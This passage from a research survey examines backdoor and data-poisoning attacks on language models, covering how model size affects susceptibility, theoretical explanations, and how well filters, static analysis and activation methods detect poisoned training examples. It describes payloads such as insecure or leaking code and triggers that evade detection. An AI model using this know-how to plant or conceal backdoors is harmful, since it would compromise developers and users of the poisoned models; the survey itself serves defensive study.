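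The reversal remained after this correction for two of the datasets. After five epochs, the probability that larger Gemma-2 models were less susceptible was 96 percent for harmful requests and over 99.9 percent for political bias. For the code backdoor it was only 64 percent, and after the second epoch it was 36 percent, which makes the usual trend more likely than the reversed one. So there is little reason to think that Gemma-2 is an exception for code.

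Nobody knows what caused the reversal. Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, but they did not test this. They also note that the smallest Gemma-2, with 2 billion parameters, was more susceptible than other models of about its size. It may be unusually vulnerable, and the larger Gemma-2 models may be no more robust than other models of their size.

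When the researchers left Gemma-2 out of the regression, the effect of size became statistically significant for every dataset and epoch except the first epoch of the code backdoor, where it was marginal. They argue that other developers may not reproduce whatever makes Gemma-2 different. This result deserves less weight than the one from all eight families, because removing the family that fits a trend worst will nearly always strengthen the trend. Without knowing the cause, we also can't tell whether the next family will behave like Gemma-2 or like the others.

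Four of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, were also fine-tuned on the code dataset. Only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor, to a moderate degree and only with 100 poisoned examples. The more capable GPT-4o did not learn it from the same data, so a backdoor that works on one model can fail on a more capable related model. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models or the details of its fine-tuning method.

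### Other experiments with code

Among code tasks, attack success rises most clearly with model size in hardware design. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. About 600 of the 12,000 training examples (5 percent) taught the models to add a hidden register, a small memory element that copies one of the circuit's inputs and could leak it. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the average attack success rate across three triggers rose from 79 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 94 percent at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model already reached 92 percent on one of the paper's two sets of tasks, so most of the rise seems to come at the smaller sizes.

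Hossen and colleagues compared seven models from three families. When they attached the malicious snippet openly to the end of the answer and used a fixed phrase as the trigger, ASR did not vary consistently with model size. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama had the highest ASR in its family. ASR was also higher for the larger DeepSeek-Coder than for the smaller one, but it was lower for the larger StarCoder2.

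They also tried two harder payloads: snippets disguised as part of the program, and snippets that run only when some condition is met. The table shows the attack success rate for each, with about 81 poisoned examples for the phrase and 162 for the topic of operating-system management.

| Model | Phrase, disguised | Phrase, dormant | Topic, disguised | Topic, dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 44% | 82% | 80% | 81% |
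| CodeLlama 13B | 76% | 95% | 77% | 81% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 87% | 95% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58% | 64% | 66% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 84% | 81% | 62% | 64% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 76% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 38% | 74% | 75% | 70% |

The largest model in a family had a higher ASR than the smallest in nine of the twelve comparisons. The differences were large with the phrase trigger (12 to 43 points) and small with the topic trigger (at most 4 points). The topic runs also used more poisoned examples, which may have reduced the effect of model size, so we can't tell from the table whether the trigger or the number of examples explains the smaller differences.

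Only one of the three results that went against the trend was large. With the phrase and a disguised snippet, the ASR of StarCoder2 fell from 76 to 38 percent between 7 and 15 billion parameters. The training settings may be partly responsible. Hossen and colleagues halved the learning rate for models with 15 billion parameters or more, and in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor needed more poisoned examples when the learning rate was lower. The lower rate may therefore have made the largest models harder to poison, and a fairer comparison might show a stronger effect of size.

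But StarCoder2-15B also resisted poisoning in another group's experiments. *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (2024), which trained code models to add malicious code, found it the most robust of the models tested. There was no similar gain in robustness between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Something particular to StarCoder2-15B, such as its original training data, may explain both results better than its size does.

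Two studies of code completion compared models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters and found little difference in how often attacks succeeded. When Aghakhani and colleagues allowed ten completions per prompt, their simplest attack succeeded 35 percent of the time on the larger model and 42 percent on the smaller one. Their TrojanPuzzle attack did better on the larger model after one epoch (27 against 18 percent), but on average all their attacks were slightly less successful on that model. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) tested three attacks on 40 prompts each. After three epochs, the larger model suggested insecure code at least once for 59 of the 120 combinations of attack and prompt and the smaller model for 55, a difference that could easily be chance.

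Results for agents also conflict. Among the agents Li and colleagues trained with 31 poisoned examples, the smallest had the most reliable backdoor. Among those Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining, the attack success rate rose as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Together, these experiments suggest a modest tendency for larger models to learn more from the same poisoned data, but a model's family and training method can easily matter more than its size. Developers and attackers therefore can't rely on size alone to predict whether a model is vulnerable.

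### Do larger models need fewer poisoned examples?

Very few researchers have varied both model size and the number of poisoned examples. Their results range from no difference between sizes to larger models needing more poisoned examples.

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models needed more poisoned examples. It tested three sizes of LLaMA trained to classify the emotion in short texts. The trigger had several parts, and the backdoor was meant to activate only when all of them appeared in the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a poison share of 3 percent gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 percent with few false activations. To do about as well, the 13-billion-parameter model needed at least 5 percent and the 30-billion-parameter model needed at least 10 percent. All three used the same dataset, so the largest model needed more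 than three times as many poisoned examples as the smallest.

The paper's explanation is that a larger model has more parameters to adjust and so needs more data to memorise the backdoor. That cannot be a general rule, because larger models learned the backdoor better from the same data in many of the experiments above. A trigger with several parts may be a special case, because the model has to learn both to produce the payload when every part is present and to withhold it when one is missing. Learning to withhold it could take more examples in a model that quickly learns to react to any one part.

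*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that a backdoor became reliable at around 50 poisoned examples in Llama models with both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". After training, the models often went on to give the harmful answer in full when the trigger was present. The threshold is approximate, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the two sizes, but the larger model clearly needed more than an eighth as many examples as the smaller one.

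In additional runs, Hu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of model size with a code payload. They planted 50,000 poisoned documents in the pretraining data for models of three sizes, trained the models further on clean data, and counted how often a rare trigger string made the models issue a malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Clean and poisoned pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | ASR in at least one of 32 attempts |
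|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

These results don't establish that larger models are easier to poison. Of the two smaller models, the larger learned the backdoor far better from the same documents, but the 4-billion-parameter model did not fit this pattern. It was also trained on more clean data, which may have weakened the backdoor. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because each row comes from a single training run. When Hu and colleagues repeated a similar experiment three times with about ten times as much poison, the ASR of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 percent.

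None of these studies compared how many poisoned examples models of different sizes need before they write insecure code. Pallakonda and colleagues needed 161 training runs to find that threshold for one backdoor in one 4-billion-parameter model, and they did not repeat the search at 8 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues tested four poison counts on models of many sizes, but they reported how much each model learned and did not look for the threshold. As of December 2026, the claim that larger models need fewer poisoned examples to learn a code backdoor is an inference from experiments that did not measure this directly.

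### When the clean data grows with the model

Souly and colleagues say that poisoning becomes easier as models get larger because larger training datasets give an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents, while 250 are still enough. They do not mean that larger models are more sensitive to each poisoned example.

The 2021 experiments on image-caption models showed a similar pattern. With the model held fixed, the attack success rate stayed almost constant as the amount of training data shrank. If the amount of clean data hardly matters, one would expect a constant poison count even if model size had no effect on how well a model learns.

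This distinction matters for fine-tuning, where the dataset does not have to grow with the model. Someone might fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 examples they would use for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The attacker then gains nothing from a larger dataset, so any advantage has to come from the model itself. For code, the small and uncertain estimate from Bowen and colleagues therefore applies, not the constant count from pretraining.

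A model that learns a backdoor quickly might also lose it quickly. Bowen and colleagues cite Anthropic's sleeper-agents experiments, in which safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. They warn that backdoors could become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. Their own experiments address only insertion, because they stopped training after the models had been trained on the poisoned data.

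## Why would a larger model learn a backdoor from fewer examples?

The most plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each training example, including poisoned ones. Nobody has shown that this causes the size trend in backdoors, and the effect may be small for backdoors that are easy to learn. Clean data does little to weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger, which explains why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as datasets grow, but not why it would fall as models grow. Safety training may also be easier to undo in larger models, but this should matter much more for backdoors that produce harmful answers than for those that produce insecure code. Researchers' training settings could also make larger models look easier to poison than they are.

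### Sample efficiency

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. The larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they reached a given loss after fewer training steps and less text. Sample efficiency improved almost a hundredfold between the smallest model and a very large one. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter later replaced the paper's well-known advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and data, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats sample efficiency as a separate finding.

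Wan et al. and Bowen et al. both suggest sample efficiency as a reason larger models are easier to poison. If it is the cause, larger models should need fewer examples to learn any new behaviour, harmful or not.

A formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives an idea of how large the gain might be. They fitted the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on a dataset of $D$ tokens until it stopped improving on new text:

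$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The first term in the brackets is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the second is the part that comes from limited data. The fitted constants are $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$, $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$, $\alpha_N = 0.076$ and $\alpha_D = 0.103$. Solving for $D$ gives the amount of text that a model needs to reach a chosen loss:

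$$D = \frac{D_c}{L^{1/\alpha_D} - (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}}$$

| Target loss | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 760 million tokens | 460 million tokens | 420 million tokens |
| 2.8 | 6.7 billion tokens | 980 million tokens | 820 million tokens |

A model ten times larger needs about 40 percent less text to reach a loss of 3.0, and about 85 percent less to reach 2.8. The saving is greater at 2.8 because the smaller model cannot get below about 2.76 with any amount of text. A larger model therefore saves the most data on tasks that a smaller one can barely learn.

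If backdoors behave in the same way, model size should matter little for an easy payload and more for a difficult one. Some of Hossen and colleagues' results fit this. When the trigger was a phrase, size made no consistent difference for an openly attached snippet, but larger models did better with a disguised snippet in two of the three model families.

The formula is only a rough guide to backdoors, because it describes average loss on ordinary text, with much larger amounts of data. It fitted poorly even for the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contained only 420,000 tokens, fewer than a single training batch in most of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

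### Memorisation of rare text

Poisoned examples are usually a tiny part of the training data, so a model's ability to remember rare text may matter more than its average loss. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the beginnings of passages from their training data and counted how often the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in size raised the rate by 19 percentage points.

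Most of the effect was memorisation, rather than larger models being better at guessing how a passage continues. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them correctly, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. However, many of the test passages appeared hundreds of times in GPT-Neo's training data, and the GPT-Neo models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times.

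In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied rare text separately in the Pythia models, which all trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size. Rare passages, meaning those with fewer than six copies in the data and no simple repeating or counting pattern, made up 4.5 percent of the text memorised by the 70-million-parameter model and 11.3 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model. The larger model also memorised more text overall, so it memorised far more rare passages. Many of these were legal or religious texts, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect the models had seen slightly different versions of them elsewhere.

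Larger models also seem to memorise examples after seeing them fewer times and to forget less of an example they have seen only once, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). This could help a backdoor survive the clean batches between poisoned examples.

However, memorising poisoned examples is different from learning a backdoor, and may even have weakened the five-example attacks by Wang and colleagues. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) tested small models with 2 to 16 layers, some of them trained on data containing backdoor patterns. Deeper models generally memorised more, but the models memorised all the backdoor patterns within five epochs and memorised random noise more gradually. A larger model's greater capacity to memorise gives it little advantage when every model learns a pattern this easily.

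### Clean data and rare triggers

Wan and colleagues used a simple word-counting classifier to choose their poisoned examples, and the same classifier shows why clean data barely opposes a rare trigger. It estimates the probability that a text is positive as

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Vx_V)$$

where $x_i$ is the number of times that word or phrase $i$ appears, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger appears, the loss on an example labelled positive changes with the trigger's weight at the rate

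$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T(1 - p)$$

A poisoned example contains the trigger, so training on it increases the trigger's weight. Clean examples don't change that weight, however many there are, because $x_T$ is zero in each of them and so the update is zero.

A language model uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can still interfere with a backdoor indirectly. If the effect is small, the number of poisoned examples needed should stay almost constant as clean data grows. Clean training should interfere more when the trigger is common, but Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones can also help the attacker.

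*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares attacks with and without a trigger. Qwen3-8B was trained to call an "oracle" instead of answering directly, either only when a trigger appeared or on every prompt. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers over others, strengthened the behaviour. The attack began to work at 40 to 45 poisoned examples with a trigger, but took about 3,000 to reach a similar level without one. The paper suggests that this is because the attack without a trigger had to overcome the model's tendency to answer directly on every prompt, while few training prompts contained the trigger.

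None of this explains why larger models would need fewer poisoned examples. In the word-counting classifier, clean examples don't affect the trigger's weight, no matter how many other weights there are. Size would matter only if larger models also learned more from each poisoned example or forgot less between them.

Souly and colleagues argue that their pretraining results are compatible with such a size effect, which would have offset any weakening of the backdoor by the extra clean data. But if the clean data hardly weakened the backdoor, the size effect was also small, at least for producing gibberish.

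In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor at similar points. In the runs with 250, the two largest models started producing gibberish earlier, which hints that larger models may need slightly fewer examples, but they still needed more than half as many as the smallest model.

### Safety training

Fine-tuning may also remove safety training more easily from larger models, as Bowen and colleagues suggest. A large model may already be able to answer a harmful request in detail, so a few examples could be enough to stop it refusing. If so, larger models should need fewer poisoned examples to give harmful answers, but not fewer to learn a harmless new behavior.

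Bowen and colleagues measured the steepest size trend for harmful requests and the flattest for the code backdoor, as this explanation predicts. But the gap between the two slopes is only about 1.5 times its standard error, if we treat the estimates as independent, so it could easily be chance. The datasets also differed in scoring scale and in whether they had a trigger.

The clean data may also have contributed to the trend for harmful requests, because the baseline was each model before fine-tuning. Earlier research found that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and OpenAI's checks blocked a GPT-4o mini trained only on passages from books. Comparing each poisoned model with one trained only on the clean data would separate the effect of the poison from that of fine-tuning itself.

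Safety training cannot explain every size trend. Wan and colleagues poisoned Tk-Instruct models that were classifying texts as positive or negative, a task with no refusals for the poisoning to undo. Larger models were still easier to poison, even when all the poisoned examples had correct labels. With 100 of these examples, the attack made the larger model in the main experiment misclassify 56 percent of negative texts, compared with only 25 percent for the 770-million-parameter model.

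The same explanation could apply to insecure code in some models but not others. Some models may have learned to write safer code during safety training, which is how Tran and colleagues explain the low success of their SQL-injection backdoor. But a developer may never have trained a model to avoid a particular flaw, and a request for an ordinary web page gives the model no reason to refuse.

### A theory of feature learning

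In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) give a mathematical account of why small amounts of poison can work. They ask how strong a trigger must be when only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, and compare a model that learns to detect the trigger with one that cannot.

Their data consists of two equally sized classes of points, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around its own centre. The two centres lie on opposite sides of zero. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves each of those points a distance $\alpha$ (the strength of the trigger) in a fixed direction $v$, and gives it the other class's label. This poisons $\pi/2$ of all the data.

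The model is a single artificial neuron that computes

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

and chooses a class according to whether the result is positive or negative. The first term is an ordinary weighted sum. The second measures how far the point lies along a direction $u$, called the feature, and squares the result. Training chooses $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the average squared error.

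Without feature learning, $\beta$ is zero and the model can use only the weighted sum. With feature learning, Seddik and Seddik assume that $u$ already points in the direction that best detects the trigger. They also assume unlimited training data, the same spread in both classes, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes.

**Without feature learning.** The poisoned points tilt the weights $w$ against the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A new point with the trigger lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so its score moves by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. If the attacker uses less poison, the trigger has to become stronger to keep this product the same:

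$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

**With feature learning.** The poisoned points make $\beta$ grow in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared feature of a new point with the trigger is itself about $\alpha^2$, so the score moves by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. This gives

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

With a sixteenth of the poison, the trigger must therefore be four times as strong without feature learning and twice as strong with it. In both cases, accuracy on clean data hardly changes and the attack success rate levels off at the same maximum. Suppose the clean model separates the classes with 93 percent accuracy, and the attacker poisons 1 percent of one class and wants a 90 percent success rate. By the formulas, the trigger must then be about 25 times the normal spread of the data in the trigger's direction without feature learning, and about 6 times with it.

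Seddik and Seddik found the same pattern in experiments based on handwritten digits and other small images. In one comparison on digits, with $\pi$ at 1 percent, the attack success rate was 97 percent with feature learning and 15 percent without. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97 percent with feature learning and 85 percent without, although the theory predicts no difference, so the two models must have differed in some way that the theory does not capture. The researchers also describe testing the two formulas on points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, rather than on the images themselves, which makes those tests less independent of the theory.

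They present the theory as a possible mechanism for the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found, but it fits that finding only loosely. The theory treats poison as a share of the data and has no poison count, because it assumes unlimited data. Under the theory with feature learning, an attacker who kept the count fixed while the dataset grew 22-fold would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, and 250 documents were still enough.

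One likely reason for the mismatch is that clean points in the theory vary randomly along the trigger's direction, so clean data always opposes the trigger to some extent. Clean data doesn't oppose a rare string that never appears in it. In the formulas, the required strength shrinks towards zero as the clean data varies less in the trigger's direction. The theory therefore seems better suited to a trigger such as a formatting style, which resembles normal variation in code, than to a rare string.

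The theory also leaves out model size, because it models a single neuron. It could explain a size trend only if larger models learned useful features more fully than smaller ones, which the paper does not examine. Seddik and Seddik leave networks with hidden layers, limited training data and features learned during training to future work. In one check, they had the model learn the direction $u$ as well. The learned direction pointed largely towards the trigger, with an overlap of 64 to 95 percent of the maximum, so their assumption about $u$ seems reasonable in their simple setting.

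### Other differences between small and large models

**Learning rate.** Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate at every model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need lower rates to train stably, and their rule of thumb for pretraining roughly halves the rate between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. A rate that is moderate for a small model may therefore be high for a large one. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, their attack's success fell from 93 to 30 percent, so the learning rate might explain some of the apparent effect of model size.

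**LoRA rank.** The rank sets the size of the small matrices that LoRA adds. For a square weight matrix with $d$ rows and columns, LoRA with rank $r$ trains $2rd$ numbers instead of $d^2$. Bowen and colleagues used a rank of 16 by default. At that rank, LoRA trains 1.6 percent as many numbers as full fine-tuning would when $d$ is 2,048, but only 0.4 percent when $d$ is 8,192. It still trains four times as many numbers for the larger matrix. It is unclear whether the percentage or the count affects backdoors more, or in which direction. Bowen and colleagues doubt that full fine-tuning would change their results much, but they did not test it.

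Models in the same family can differ in their original training as well as their size. Distillation, for instance, is the suggested cause of Gemma-2's reversed trend. Models from different families are even harder to compare. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 9 poisoned examples and Qwen3-8B needed 30, but the researchers don't attribute the difference to any one factor because the models also differ in architecture and fine-tuning method.

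A small model may learn when to misbehave but be unable to carry out the payload, such as writing working malicious code. Its attack success rate would then be low because it programs poorly, and more poisoned examples might not help. Agents that must issue an exact command are especially likely to have this problem.

Bowen and colleagues' scoring formula for their code backdoor could make this problem worse. It subtracts 3 from a quality rating of 1 to 5 and multiplies the result by a term that is positive for flawed code and negative for safe code. Very poor safe code therefore gets the same top score as excellent flawed code, although the researchers say a useless answer scores zero. If they used the formula as printed, the scores of weaker models may be misleading. Reporting the share of answers with the flaw separately from code quality would avoid this.

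### Separating the explanations

A good test would use a model family, such as Pythia, in which every size was trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers would fine-tune each size on the same clean examples with several poison counts, and repeat each setting with different random seeds. So that the result doesn't depend on the choice of learning rate, they would try several rates at each size and compare models that had learned the clean task equally well.

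They would also need at least three payloads that models of every size can produce: a harmless change (such as switching language), a simple flaw in code, and an answer that safety training normally prevents. A run with plenty of poisoned examples would confirm that even the smallest model can produce each one. Testing every model before and after the same safety training would show whether that training matters.

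| Possible cause | Expected result as models grow | Test that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Fewer examples needed for all three payloads | Larger models learn ordinary new tasks faster but need just as many poisoned examples |
| Better memory for rare text | More exact copying of poisoned examples, and perhaps fewer needed | Copying increases but the backdoor works no better on new prompts |
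| Easier removal of safety training | Fewer examples needed only for answers that safety training prevents | The same trend appears before safety training |
| Unequal training settings | A trend at one shared learning rate | The trend remains when each size has a suitable rate |

Researchers would need to test the effect of clean data separately because it could hide an effect of model size. They could keep the model and the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean examples, once with a rare string as the trigger and once with a common feature such as the date. If clean data matters only through what it teaches the model about the trigger, the extra examples should barely affect the rare-string backdoor but could weaken the date backdoor. Repeating the test at each model size would show whether larger models also lose less of the backdoor during clean training.

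## Can poisoned examples be found before training?

Developers can find some poisoned examples before training, but not reliably. Automatic filters can catch nearly all examples that contain an odd word or an out-of-place line of code. They do much worse when the trigger is an ordinary feature of code, when no existing rule describes the flaw, or when each example looks harmless by itself. Reading a random sample protects a small dataset but does little for a large one. Even an imperfect filter stops a backdoor if it leaves fewer poisoned examples than the backdoor needs.

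### Reading a random sample

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ examples in a dataset are poisoned and that someone reads $m$ examples chosen at random. Each one has a probability of $1 - k/n$ of being clean, so the probability of finding at least one poisoned example is

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^m$$

With 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, someone who reads 1,000 has a 39 percent chance of finding one. In the next table, the poison count stays at 50 and the dataset size varies.

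| Dataset size | Chance of finding at least one in 1,000 | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | about 600 |
| 100,000 | 39% | about 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | about 60,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.5% | about 600,000 |

The last column is roughly $3n/k$. A backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned examples in a large dataset as in a small one, so the reviewer's work grows in proportion to the dataset while the attacker's hardly grows.

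The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned example they read. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding one among 100,000 falls from 39 percent to 22 percent. Finding one doesn't remove the others, but if the reviewer can tell from it that the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search for that phrase will find the rest.

### What a filter has to achieve

An automatic filter can check every example, but it makes mistakes. Its recall is the share of poisoned examples it flags, its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

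Precision is usually poor because poisoned examples are so rare. In a dataset with 50 poisoned examples among 100,000, a filter with perfect recall and a 7 percent false positive rate flags all 50 along with about 7,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged examples are poisoned. A developer who can do without 7 percent of the data can delete everything the filter flags, but someone who wants to know whether an attack took place has to read thousands of harmless examples.

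A filter with low recall can stop a small attack but not a large one. If a backdoor needs 50 poisoned examples, a filter that catches 60 percent of what the attacker planted is enough against 100 examples, because only 40 remain. If the attacker planted 1,000, the filter leaves 400, which is more than enough for the backdoor.

### Examples with unusual loss

A model that has learned the task should have a high loss on mislabelled examples. Wan and colleagues used this to look for the 100 mislabelled texts in their "James Bond" attack. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the poisoned data for two epochs, then removed the examples with the highest loss.

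Filtering out 6.3 percent of the training set removed half of the poisoned examples. It also removed roughly 265 clean examples, or 5 percent of the clean data, from a dataset of about 5,000. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 93 percent to 35 percent, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3 percent.

How well the method works depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. Before any fine-tuning, many clean examples also have a high loss, and Wan and colleagues would have had to remove 22.4 percent of the data to eliminate half of the poison. After six epochs, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and they would have had to remove 53.2 percent. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't directly determine the best time to measure.

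Filtering training examples by loss has worked badly on code. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested a filter that flagged examples with unusually low loss, using a completion model with 350 million parameters. The poisoned examples shared part of a trigger phrase, which the model should learn to predict easily. At one setting the filter found only 1 percent of the poisoned examples, and finding 80 percent of them meant discarding about 72 percent of the dataset. Code is repetitive, so many clean examples probably have low loss too.

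A filter can instead look for individual tokens that don't belong. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simple language model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code to predict each token from the three before it. Their tool, KillBadCode, deletes one token at a time from every example and uses the model to check whether the remaining code becomes more predictable. It adds up the improvement for each token across the dataset, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as possible triggers, and removes every example that contains one.

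Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on four code tasks with five types of trigger, poisoning 1 percent of the data each time. It found every poisoned example in all 20 tests. The abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.3 percent, but the rates in the detailed results average closer to 7 percent and range from 0.5 to 23 percent. The paper also reports an average precision of about 90 percent or more on each task, but that would require about half of the examples to be poisoned. With 1 percent poisoned, precision would be about 13 percent.

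The method seems to work because it adds up the scores across the dataset. In *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar triggers, lines of dead code, by comparing each line only with the rest of its own file. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, their method had an F1 score of 0.28. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect filter scores 1. One version of an older method designed for ordinary text scored 0.09, about what a filter would get by flagging everything.

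KillBadCode examines only code, so it cannot find a trigger in a comment or in the user's request. It would therefore miss the year in the year-based backdoor.

### Words that go with the payload

A trigger has to appear with the payload more often than chance would suggest, and a word count can reveal this. Raghuram and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each word $w$, they calculated

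$$\text{score}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{positive})}{P(w \mid \text{negative})}$$

where each probability is the word's share of all the words in reviews with that label. They then inserted the highest-scoring words into negative reviews and checked whether a model fine-tuned on the suspect data changed its answer. This second step separates triggers from words that are common in positive reviews for ordinary reasons, but it requires a trial round of training.

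When the researchers added "Seriously" to 5 percent of the positive reviews and kept the correct labels, the word had the highest score of any, 2.71 against 2.34 for the next. It still stood out at 1 and 3 percent, which was too little poison for a strong backdoor. In another experiment, which changed the labels, 20 poisoned reviews (0.2 percent of the data) produced a perfect attack success rate, and the defence had to test more candidate words to find the trigger.

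Code datasets don't come with labels such as positive and negative, so a developer would have to separate flawed code from safe code before using the same test.

### Static analysis

Static analysis programs search code for known security flaws without running it, so they can find a poisoned example by its payload, whatever the trigger is. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), Improta tested Semgrep, a static analysis program that compares code with a library of patterns for unsafe practices, on a dataset of 1,200 Python examples. The poisoned examples contained security flaws but no trigger.

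| Poison share | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 91 | – |
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 | 30% |
| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 | 54% |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 | 80% |

Semgrep found about 60 percent of the poisoned examples at every poisoning level. Precision rose mainly because there were more of them to find, so the 80 percent figure is a poor guide to a realistic attack. At the same detection and false-positive rates, Semgrep would find about 30 of 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 and flag more than 7,000 clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would leave 20 poisoned examples, which might be too few to make a model write security flaws when triggered.

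A rule-based scanner can find only the flaws that its rules describe. A missing permission check may look normal without the rest of the application, and training examples are often short fragments. Some payloads are not security flaws, such as the reassuring sentence that Wang and colleagues trained their code summarisers to produce. The survey *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which language models wrote vulnerable code that escaped both static analysis and detectors based on language models.

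Even an unreliable analyser could provide the labels that a word count needs. In the invented dataset of 10,000 examples, the 200 flawed ones give the year as 2024 and the clean ones give it as 2023. If the analyser flagged 60 percent of the flawed examples and 7 percent of the clean ones, 2024 would appear in 120 of the 806 flagged examples (15 percent) but only 80 of the 9,194 others (0.9 percent). That difference would disappear if the analyser had no rule for the flaw. None of these researchers tested an analyser combined with a word count, and real data would be less tidy because clean examples would also mention 2024.

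A detector trained on examples of malicious code doesn't depend on written rules, but it can still miss enough poisoned examples for the attack to work. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) filtered 1,000 examples of hardware code with two trained detectors. One scored the wording of each request, and the other examined how data flows through the circuit. Filtering lowered the attack success rate only from 94 to 91 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96 to 94 percent in CodeLlama-13B. The paper doesn't report how many poisoned examples the detectors missed.

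### Internal activations

Another approach is to train a model on the suspect data and look for examples whose activations (the numbers the model computes internally) are unusual. If the model reaches its answer by recognising a trigger, its activations may differ from those for clean examples.

Activation clustering compresses the lists and sorts them into two groups, one of which should contain the poison. Spectral signatures instead look for the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most. Each example gets the score

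$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is its list of activations and $\bar{h}$ is the average list. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores. Both methods assume that the poison accounts for one of the largest differences in the data. Code varies in so many other ways that this is often false.

Sun and colleagues compared both methods with KillBadCode. The table shows recall averaged over the five triggers, with the false positive rate in brackets.

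| Task | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 27% (26%) | 26% (13%) | 100% (10%) |
| Finding duplicated code | 23% (34%) | 1% (3%) | 100% (9%) |
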